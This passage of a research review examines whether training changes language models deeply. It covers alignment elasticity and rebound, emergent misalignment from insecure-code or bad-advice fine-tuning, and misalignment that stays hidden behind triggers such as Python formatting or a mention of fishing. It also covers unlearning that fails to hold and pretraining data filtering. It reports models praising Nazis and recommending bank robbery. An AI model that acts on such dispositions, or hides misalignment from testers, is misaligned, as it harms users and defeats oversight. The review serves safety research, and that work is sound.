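The difference between a capability and an inclination matters most for the letter-counting experiment. Jain and colleagues define a capability as something a simple calculation can read off from inside the network, whatever the network does. By that definition, the fine-tuned model could still count a's, but the result doesn't show whether it had any inclination to. The story experiment comes somewhat closer to measuring a tendency because it tracked how often twists appeared in the models' stories.

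Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, show that safety training can affect a model's tendency to attribute minds to things, including itself, quite differently from its theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what people believe and want, which tests can measure with questions about stories. The researchers switched off the internal pattern that produces refusals in three small chat models. The models then rated their own consciousness about 2 points higher and their own agency nearly 3 points higher on scales from 0 to 10. Their scores on three tests of theory of mind didn't change significantly.

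These ratings suggest that safety training had suppressed a way of talking but left a related skill intact, though they are not evidence that the models have minds. However, a model without its refusal pattern differs from one that never had safety training, and the intervention might have made the models more willing to agree with claims in general. Their ratings of human minds rose much less, which is evidence against a general increase in agreement, unless those ratings were already near the top of the scale.

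The toxicity experiment concerns a tendency, because GPT-2 produced abuse that the prompts never asked for. It is harder to say whether that tendency survived training. The weights that promote insults were intact, but the network no longer activated them so readily. Suppose a man who used to swear whenever he was provoked no longer feels provoked. He still knows the words, but that is only an ability, and his disposition seems to have changed. If he instead feels as provoked as ever but holds back, he has suppressed the disposition. Reactivating the weights directly can't distinguish these cases, because it shows that the weights can still produce insults when activated, not that the model is still inclined to activate them. The toxicity that remained after training is better evidence that some of the inclination survived.

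The findings about the first few words also concern tendencies, not only abilities. Qi and colleagues measured what the chat models were likely to write next and found that, partway through a harmful reply, they were likely to continue it. They resemble a person who has learned not to start lies but whose old disposition is otherwise unchanged, so he continues a lie without hesitation once he is in the middle of one. The planted behaviour was also a tendency, since the tag alone was enough to bring it out, but most safety training did not change it.

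A better relearning test could separate ability from tendency. It would need a comparison model that has the ability but has never had the tendency, such as one that understands insults and can quote them but has never been inclined to use them. If a safety-trained model became abusive again after far fewer examples than the comparison model needed, the difference would have to come from a surviving tendency. None of these experiments included such a model. The control model in the story experiment had never seen a plot twist, so it lacked both the ability and the tendency, and its slower learning can't show which of the two the other models had kept.

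## Training a behaviour in and then out again

If safety training changes a pretrained model only superficially, further training might easily undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* by training behaviours into language models and then out again. Their work is the closest parallel in machine learning to the claim that a person's dispositions resist change.

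"Language Models Resist Alignment" defines elasticity as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training. It divides elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, so that training it away from that behaviour is harder than training it back. Rebound is the return to that behaviour, which the paper claims is faster the more fine-tuning has changed the model. Formally, a model is elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back to within a small distance of its original behaviour using far less data than it took to change it. For example, a model would be elastic if it took 10,000 examples to make it polite and only 100 to make it as rude as before.

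### Why the smaller dataset loses

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by the sizes of the datasets. Their theorem considers a model fitted to a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and a much smaller one, such as the safety data. According to the theorem, training the model on a still smaller third dataset changes its fit to each of the first two datasets in inverse proportion to that dataset's size.

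Fit here means how well the model can compress the data. Words the model gives a higher probability get shorter codes, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The average code length is the ordinary training loss in different units, so a rise in either means a worse fit.

Suppose the pretraining data consist of a million replies, half polite and half rude, and the safety data of 100 replies, all polite. The pretraining set is 10,000 times larger. A model fitted to all the replies together is polite 50.005 per cent of the time. Adding a single rude reply as the disturbance raises the loss on the safety data by about one millionth and lowers the loss on the pretraining data by about one ten-billionth. The fit to the safety data therefore changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

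The difference arises because the combined model already fits the pretraining data almost as well as possible. A loss curve is nearly flat near its lowest point, so a small change to the model barely affects its loss on that data. The model is far from the best fit to the safety data, and the loss curve for that data is steep there, so a small change has a larger effect.

In symbols, the theorem has this form:

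dγ(safety)/dl = Θ(−k × dγ(pretraining)/dl)

Here γ is the compressed length of a dataset, adjusted so that different datasets are comparable, and a lower γ means a better fit. The numbers k and l are the sizes of the pretraining set and the disturbance, each divided by the size of the safety set. The theorem requires k to be very large and l far below 1. Θ means the two sides match up to a constant factor.

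This version comes from the Peking University research group's project page. The 2024 paper has no minus sign, so both values of γ move in the same direction. Its definition of γ also conflicts with its statement that lower values mean a better fit. The ratio of k is the same in both versions, and the example with polite and rude replies matches the signs on the project page.

Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. A dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in how well the model fits the dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one is 10,000 times stiffer than the other, a pull that stretches the soft spring by 100 millimetres stretches the stiff one by only 0.01 millimetres.

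### Does the theorem describe real training?

The proof assumes that the probabilities of different replies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few replies are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. It may not matter much, since the example with polite and rude replies gives the same ratio without it. Several problems they do not list seem more serious.

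The theorem assumes one model fitted to all the data at once. In the example, the safety data raised the rate of polite replies only from 50 to 50.005 per cent, so the theorem describes a model on which safety training had almost no effect. Real safety training has a much larger effect, as the refusals of Llama 2's chat version showed. The theorem could still fit this result if pretraining text contains few harmful requests in chat form, because the safety data would then have much less pretraining data to outweigh. But both the relevant ratio and the advantage that the theorem gives to pretraining would then be far below 10,000.

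Developers train on one dataset after another, which favours whatever came last, as it did in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. Fitting both sets of sums at once would have favoured neither, because they were equal in size. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives further evidence that timing matters. It compared models that were trained on aligned and misaligned material on different schedules during pretraining. After the same kind of fine-tuning, all of them usually behaved well, but models from one schedule were more likely to give misaligned replies to prompts designed to bring them out. The theorem covers only the amount and content of the data, so it can't explain an effect of order.

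The theorem shows which fit is more sensitive to a disturbance, but whether that fit improves or worsens depends on the disturbance, so new data do not necessarily move a model back towards pretraining. If the extra reply in the example had been polite, the fit to the safety data would have improved and the fit to the pretraining data would have become slightly worse.

### Forward and backward training

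To test whether pretrained models resist change, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a snapshot after each part. Each snapshot generated replies to a set of new prompts. The researchers then trained earlier snapshots to imitate the replies of later ones (forward training) and later snapshots to imitate those of earlier ones (backward training). If pretrained models resist change, backward training should be easier and have a lower loss.

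The researchers used two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and one of Llama 3, with 8 billion. The datasets were Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe replies. With three pairs of snapshots for each model and dataset, there were 27 comparisons, and the backward loss was lower in every one. These are five of them:

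| Model and dataset | Snapshots | Backward loss | Forward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2008 | 0.2427 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 | 0.1% |

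Twenty-seven results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, even though comparisons for the same model and dataset share snapshots. But many of the differences are small. The median is about 8 per cent, and six of the nine on the safety data are below 3 per cent. The losses have no error ranges, so it is hard to tell whether the smallest differences would appear again in a second run.

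It is also doubtful that the comparison measures resistance. When a model learns to imitate text, its loss is the sum of how far its predictions are from the author's and how unpredictable the text is even to its author. Suppose an earlier snapshot writes replies with an unpredictability of 0.15, a later one writes replies with 0.19, and each snapshot's predictions are 0.01 away from the other's. The backward loss is then 0.16 and the forward loss 0.20, although neither direction involves a greater change. Subtracting each snapshot's loss on its own replies would separate the two components, but the published comparison uses only the total.

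The comparisons are also all between snapshots that had already had some fine-tuning, so none of them tests a return to the pretrained model. The later snapshots had passed through the earlier states, and a model may return easily to a recent state whatever its pretraining data contained.

### Adding a behaviour and reversing it

The rebound experiment is a more direct test. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the models continued film reviews from the first few words, and the positive examples were favourable reviews. In the other, they answered questions, and the positive examples were safe answers. Separate models scored the results.

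Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a small number of negative examples and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. Starting higher left more room to fall, which could explain the faster drop but not the lower final scores.

After the initial drop, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues think this is resistance to further change, because by then the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. For the reviews, at least, the decline might also have slowed because the share of favourable ones can't fall below zero. And since the negative examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, some decline would occur even in a model with no tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour.

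The experiment also goes beyond the theorem, which applies only when the disturbing dataset is much smaller than the safety dataset. That condition holds when 10,000 positive examples are followed by 100 negative ones, but not when 1,000 are followed by 2,000.

Follow-up tests by Ji and colleagues strengthen the evidence for this pattern. In the film-review task, rebound still occurred when they used direct preference optimization for the reversal. It also occurred when they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards, so the effect does not depend on the first behaviour being a good one.

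Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. Most of the experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, but the film-review task produced the same kind of rebound in a Qwen model with 72 billion. The theorem doesn't predict the effect of size, because the ratio k depends on the amounts of data, not the number of weights.

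The theory does predict that more pretraining should strengthen rebound. Ji and colleagues tested this on snapshots of TinyLlama, a small model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and rebound increased as expected. In a further test, it also increased across snapshots at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens, a tenfold range. This is the best support for the theory, but the model has also learned more by the later snapshots, and that alone might change how it responds to fine-tuning.

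### A different explanation for rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found rebound in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained models to give safe replies and then unsafe ones, and in a separate experiment trained them to give misaligned replies and then harmless ones. In both cases, behaviour quickly returned to its starting level. A few steps of harmless training removed most of the misaligned behaviour.

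They found that the behaviour returned rapidly however long the first stage of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues reported that more training made it return faster. The evidence that rebound occurs therefore looks stronger than the evidence that deeper training strengthens it.

Huang and colleagues also explain rebound without appealing to the amount of pretraining data. When a model learns by imitation, each gradient step raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. Huang and colleagues call the first effect the driving force and the second the rebound force. In the simplest version of their equation, for a single choice of word, the rebound force is:

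−R × purity(aligned) + (1 − R) × purity(other)

R is the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. Purity is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible words within each kind of reply, so it is 1 if only one word is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. A negative result means the model is pushed away from aligned replies.

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and starts every refusal with the same word, while its other replies are spread evenly over ten opening words. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals were also spread evenly over ten words, the force would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. When every refusal starts with the same word, the model's safe behaviour depends entirely on predicting that word, so training on anything else quickly weakens the behaviour.

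To test this, Huang and colleagues gave models safety examples that ranged from one fixed template to replies in many styles. Among models that were equally safe after this training, those given narrower examples lost their safe behaviour faster, whether the later training used unsafe replies or the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Every model had already trained on Alpaca before the safety stage, so some of the change in the Alpaca case may have been a return to familiar material rather than an effect of unrelated training.

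Huang and colleagues could not measure the theory's two forces in a large model, and they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as direct proof. The theory covers only imitation with limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

### The reversal leaves a trace

Huang and colleagues then repeated the original training as a third stage. They selected models whose behaviour had returned to about the pretrained level, so that all started from a similar score. The longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned the behaviour in the third. This held for safe replies, misaligned replies, and both favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

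This is a relearning test, and its result counts against a strict reading of elasticity. If the model had returned fully to its pretrained state, the length of its first training would not have affected how fast it relearned. The reversal suppressed the trained behaviour but left some of the training's effects in the network. Ji and colleagues could not have detected this, because they judged the return only by sentiment and safety scores.

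Because of this trace, a model that has lost its safe behaviour may recover it quickly, but one that once learned to behave badly may also relapse quickly after its developer has corrected it. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by its current behaviour alone. It is unknown how strong the trace would be after a much longer reversal.

### What "resists" means here

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the idea of elasticity to individual training examples, describes a "restoring force" that pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. In both this theory and the original theory of elasticity, words such as "force" and "resistance" refer only to how training data and gradient steps affect probabilities. The average of a million exam marks resists change in a similar sense, because one more mark is a tiny share of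 the total. Neither theory requires the network to know that it is in training or to prefer one outcome to another.

The comparison with springs is also misleading because a stretched spring returns as soon as someone lets go, whereas a fine-tuned network stays where it is when training stops, since nothing changes its weights. The network returns only if further training pushes it back. In Huang and colleagues' equation, the rebound force and the driving force cancel out if the new training text matches what the model already writes.

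These experiments also show that a model's behaviour is easy to change. A few thousand examples were enough to make a model's reviews more favourable or its answers safer, while in Lefevor and colleagues' study, people who were trying to change their attractions showed no average change over two years. Rebound is evidence that changes to a network, though easy to make, may not last. However, the old behaviour returned in these experiments only after researchers intervened again, not in a model left alone.

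## Small updates that change behaviour widely

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of training on writing insecure computer code, and the model began to give malicious answers on many subjects that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. The result is a strong reason not to judge how deeply training has changed a network by the size of the update.

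### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each followed by code with a security flaw. The users never asked for insecure code, and the replies never warned them about it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). After training, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

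Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect. The team suggested that a legitimate request explains why the code is flawed without implying that its writer is malicious.

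A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight questions 20 per cent of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team had selected those eight because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. When the team reworded prompts to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The change therefore carried over to new situations, but it was much stronger when the prompts resembled the training material.

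### How small the update can be

Experiments like this often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify them. In its smallest form, rank 1, the extra numbers for a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights are two lists of 5,120. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of one number from each list, so training sets only 10,240 numbers but can shift all 26 million weights in the table. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single table of weights.

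An update with few trained parameters can still have a strong effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed Turner's set-up and used a scaling factor of 256 to strengthen the adapter's effect. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how deep a change goes, just as the number of weights altered by reinforcement learning is.

### OpenAI's follow-up

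Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect wasn't specific to code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one subject at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

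Broad malice doesn't seem to have been present in GPT-4o before the training, hidden by its refusals, although the comparison with conversion therapy might suggest it was. The researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment before it was trained on the bad advice, because of failures in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only afterwards. Rao and colleagues also found that a standard test of harmful requests barely detected emergent misalignment, which mainly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions.

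Wang and colleagues then looked for the change inside GPT-4o with the sparse autoencoder described earlier. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested whether strengthening each one made the original model misaligned. The "misaligned persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on the words of morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. They could distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by how much this feature's activity had risen. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, though the model's answers still looked normal.

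OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in one trained on bad legal advice. The feature is clearly part of the cause, but misalignment seems to arise in other ways too. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining selected features during training prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but it re-emerged as training continued.

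### Reversal with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues next trained the insecure-code model on secure code. After 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had misaligned it, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned after a similar amount of training. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after 720 examples. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misalignment more than it undid the training to write insecure code.

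*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 kinds of training data, which combined three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. Training on good examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero, whichever kind of bad data had caused it.

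Some of this speed may be misleading. Rao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Just 40 good examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model a second time. Differences in length may also have affected other reports of quick reversal.

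### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and ran the same training twice on each of 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. Only two models became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did once. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code version scored on a ten-point alignment scale.

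| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Training on insecure code was more likely to misalign larger models, though training on bad advice can misalign much smaller ones. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early. Learning the coding task therefore did not require the broader change in behaviour.

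The educational control has held up less well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8 per cent after the educational version, the reverse of the original pattern. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after the educational training, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar educational explanation. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with or without the explanation.

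Low rates are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences made 5.9 per cent of coherent answers misaligned, so a rate of that size may reflect a general disturbance from fine-tuning. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate for the same set of answers can also change substantially with the judge or the threshold. The 20 per cent rate in GPT-4o is harder to dismiss, because models trained on matching good data didn't show it.

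### What the good examples leave behind

A change of setting can bring some of the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then answered ordinary questions almost normally, but when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41 per cent of them were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. This resembles the way a rat's fear returns when the rat goes back to the chamber where it learned the fear, though very little of the model's misalignment returned.

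Much more of the misalignment stayed hidden when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions but to 22.3 per cent of those with the Python instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

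In the rebound experiments, models that had trained longer on bad advice relearned it faster after a reversal, which also suggests that some effect of the bad training remains. Huang and colleagues measured the probability that these models gave to the original bad advice once their behaviour had returned to its starting level. In Gemma 2 2B, after the longest first round of training, the probability of each word or fragment was still about 20 per cent higher on average than before any bad training. This may be a remnant of malice, or the model may only have become more familiar with the style and subject matter of the advice. Comparing it with a twin trained only on the good advice would help to separate these explanations.

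### A switch or a new disposition?

The quick change in both directions may mean that training only switches the model between tendencies it already has. Internet text contains many villains, and a model that has learned to predict that text can produce what they say. Bad examples might strengthen the tendency to answer like a villain and good examples weaken it again, while both tendencies remain in the network throughout. Training would then need to add little that is new, which would explain why so few examples have such wide effects.

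Nadaf's main experiment supports this account. He had a model process identical replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. Before any bad training, the differences for four unrelated subjects lay largely along the same few directions. Removing those directions from the activations during bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the untouched model made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

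This is good evidence that the training used something already in the model. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have prevented it from learning much from the bad examples. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already had assistant training, so the structure might not come from pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that it does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, pretrained models' activations on the test questions predicted how well aligned the answers would be after narrow training.

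The other reading is that training created a new disposition from old abilities. Before it was trained on insecure code, GPT-4o could write a villain's lines but wasn't inclined to recommend crimes to someone who needed money. An honest person who took up lying would likewise have a new disposition but no new skill. The model without safety training fits this reading, since it had no general tendency to give malicious answers until the bad training. Even a new disposition could be easy to reverse, so the 120 examples don't settle the question.

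On both readings, the model could already produce malicious text, and training made it do so in new circumstances. The readings differ on whether it was already inclined to. Testing a model that has the ability but has never had the tendency, like the one missing from the toxicity experiment, would help decide between them. If such a model needed far more bad examples than GPT-4o to become broadly misaligned, GPT-4o probably already had a tendency that the training switched on. If both models changed equally fast, the ability alone would be enough to explain the effect.

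A similar comparison with a model that had never behaved well could show whether GPT-4o's good disposition survived the bad training. Huang and colleagues found that even pretrained models with only light training on ordinary instructions recovered quickly. Retained safety training can't explain those recoveries, but a more general habit of giving sensible answers might.

### Cheap in both directions

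On either reading, training changed GPT-4o's behaviour across many situations with a few thousand examples, and mostly changed it back with about a hundred. This is very different from the human evidence on sexual orientation. The difference is in how easily behaviour shifts, not in how precisely anyone can direct it. The model praised Nazis after training on insecure-code examples that contained no such praise.

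Such an easy correction may not last, particularly in a model that has learned the bad behaviour before. A developer who wants it to last would need to show that it survives further training and prompts that resemble the original bad examples.

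## Building the model again from different data

A developer who doubts that a correction will last can train a new model from scratch without the data that caused the problem, whereas a person cannot grow up again with a different childhood.

The simplest way to rebuild a model from different data is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training text before training begins. This takes far more work than unlearning, which starts from a finished model, but researchers have turned to it largely because abilities removed by unlearning tend to come back.

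### Why unlearned abilities come back

Unlearning methods target unwanted material in different ways. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on text the model should still handle well. Maximum-entropy training makes the model spread its probability evenly over all possible next words when it processes the unwanted text. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the network's activations in a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject. These methods can make an ability almost disappear, but a few steps of fine-tuning often restore it.

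Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning methods fail because they imitate ignorance badly, by making the imitation nearly perfect. They trained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second network on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English-only one's next-word probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, it had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

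A third network, trained from random weights to match the same English-only outputs, then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did. The two networks trained to match those outputs did so equally well, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights. The same thing happened with addition and subtraction in place of English, and multiplication and division in place of Korean. Training a network to behave as if it had never learned something can therefore leave much of the learning in place, even when the behaviour is right in every test.

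### Filtering out knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering on a larger scale to build models that lacked certain dual-use biology knowledge, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses. They used harmless questions about related science as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. Documents with at least two of these terms could then go to a small language model trained to tell the unwanted biology from the ordinary kind. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without.

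The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. But on biology questions, they scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Hiding the other answers mattered because a model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without using any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while guessing at random among the four options would score 25.

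To test whether the ignorance would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen to a few hundred steps. The filtered models also stayed ignorant after training on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

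This protection has limits. When the test included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as readily as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time. The collection of texts and test questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

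The researchers also trained models on false biology to make them misinformed rather than just ignorant. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false texts may have familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a different addition to filtering. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, to make the model worse at predicting it. In the two-weight example, reversing the gradient step would have raised the total for question A from 0.5 to 2, further from the wanted −1. Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression, although it hinders the model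 from learning medicine during pretraining rather than hiding an ability the model already has.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering removes individual medical words instead of whole documents.

| Weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
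|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times longer after suppression during pretraining than after filtering alone. Suppression raised the model's loss on biology questions somewhat more than filtering did, but less than token filtering or RMU. The RMU figures come from models trained on filtered text, so they don't show how well unlearning alone would work on a model that had learned medicine.

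The results depended heavily on how the training software handled its running averages of recent gradients, which it uses to adjust each step. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared these averages, the finished model performed much worse on medicine, but nearly all of the extra deficit disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. With separate averages, the model performed better on medicine before fine-tuning and was at least as hard to retrain. A model's performance before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will learn.

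Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each version only once, so another run might give a different ratio.

### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

Filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training in one study, but in the other their resistance failed after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. These results are compatible because the studies gave the models different tasks.

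O'Brien and colleagues asked models about particular facts, such as which mutations appeared in a published virus experiment. A model can't work out such facts from other text. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts every word of a medical paper. Many of those words are ordinary English, standard scientific phrasing or general biology, most of which a filtered model has already learned. The unfiltered model that set the target had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with a little training on PubMed by learning the papers' style and few of their facts.

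The attacks differed too. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that would retrain each model fastest, and counted training only until the model reached the target. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate in their main attack and measured how much the models learned over a long run. They say a different attack might recover more.

Scale may also explain part of the gap. The models in the first study had nearly seven times as many weights as the largest in the second and were trained on over 25 times as much text, so the unfiltered version had more opportunity to get ahead. But size alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because larger filtered models caught up slightly faster in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

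Even within the second study, the comparison depends on the measure. When fine-tuning ended, the suppressed models still did worse on medical exam questions than the ordinary filtered ones, but they had no advantage over models with token filtering. The 20 to 1 ratio applies to predicting PubMed papers, and the benefit for answering medical questions could be much smaller.

Not having learned something is also different from resisting it. Someone who has never played chess doesn't know the openings, but may learn them as quickly as any other beginner. Filtering by itself creates this kind of ignorance. In a relearning test, the filtered model is the comparison model that never learned the material, so even perfect removal from a trained model would only slow relearning to the filtered model's pace. By that standard, filtering hasn't failed when a filtered model learns medicine from 100,000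 tokens, because a beginner needs only that much text.

The suppressed model learned 20 times more slowly than the beginner, so something in it must have hindered the learning. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether it had less medical knowledge left or its knowledge was organised differently, and as with Bouton's rats, slow learning can't show which.

### Filtering and tendencies

Filtering may work less well for dispositions than for knowledge, such as knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain.

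They suggest that a fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't require such precise knowledge, and a model can develop it from many kinds of text. The model may also need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, drawn from studies that differed in many other ways.

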